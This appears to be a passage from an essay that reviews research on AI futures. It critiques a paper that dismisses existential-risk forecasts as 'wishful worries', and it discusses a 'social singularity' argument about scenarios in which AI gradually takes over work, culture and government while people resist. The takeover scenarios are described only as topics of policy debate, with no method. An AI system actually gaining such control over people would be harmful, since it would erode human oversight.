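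This is a fair criticism of the papers, because people decide whether to fund a model, connect it to other systems or switch it off. It is less fair to AI-risk communities, which publish much of their work on forums and in reports that the databases don't cover. MIRI's treaty proposal, for example, is largely about chip factories and government power. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their method missed some views. They also searched before much of the political activity of 2025 and 2026.

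Their conclusion goes further than their evidence. They say that these predicted futures are closer to "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. But a forecast that ignores society could also underestimate the danger, since competition between companies might make AI more dangerous than its technical design suggests. They also say that attention to one future takes resources from other problems. That may be true of budgets, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such effect on people's worries. In one passage they credit Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he is one of the best-known opponents of that concern.

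Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds a similar gap in scenarios that do discuss society. In these scenarios, people gradually lose influence as AI takes over work, culture and government. Jedlička objects that the scenarios show each change making the next one worse while hardly anyone fights back. He expects conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who lose their work or independence to it. The expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", even if superintelligence never arrived.

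The marches, lawsuits and bills of 2026 support Jedlička's claim that people will not simply watch, but they don't yet show that resistance can change the outcome. His own example is the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 but didn't stop it from spreading.

If he is right, forecasters have to consider the effects of their own forecasts. A warning that persuades governments to stop a dangerous project may look foolish afterwards, because the disaster it predicted did not happen. The AI Futures Project partly allows for this by assuming, in its forecast for 2027, that nobody deliberately slows development. People who state a P(doom) seldom say whether the number includes the effect of their warnings.
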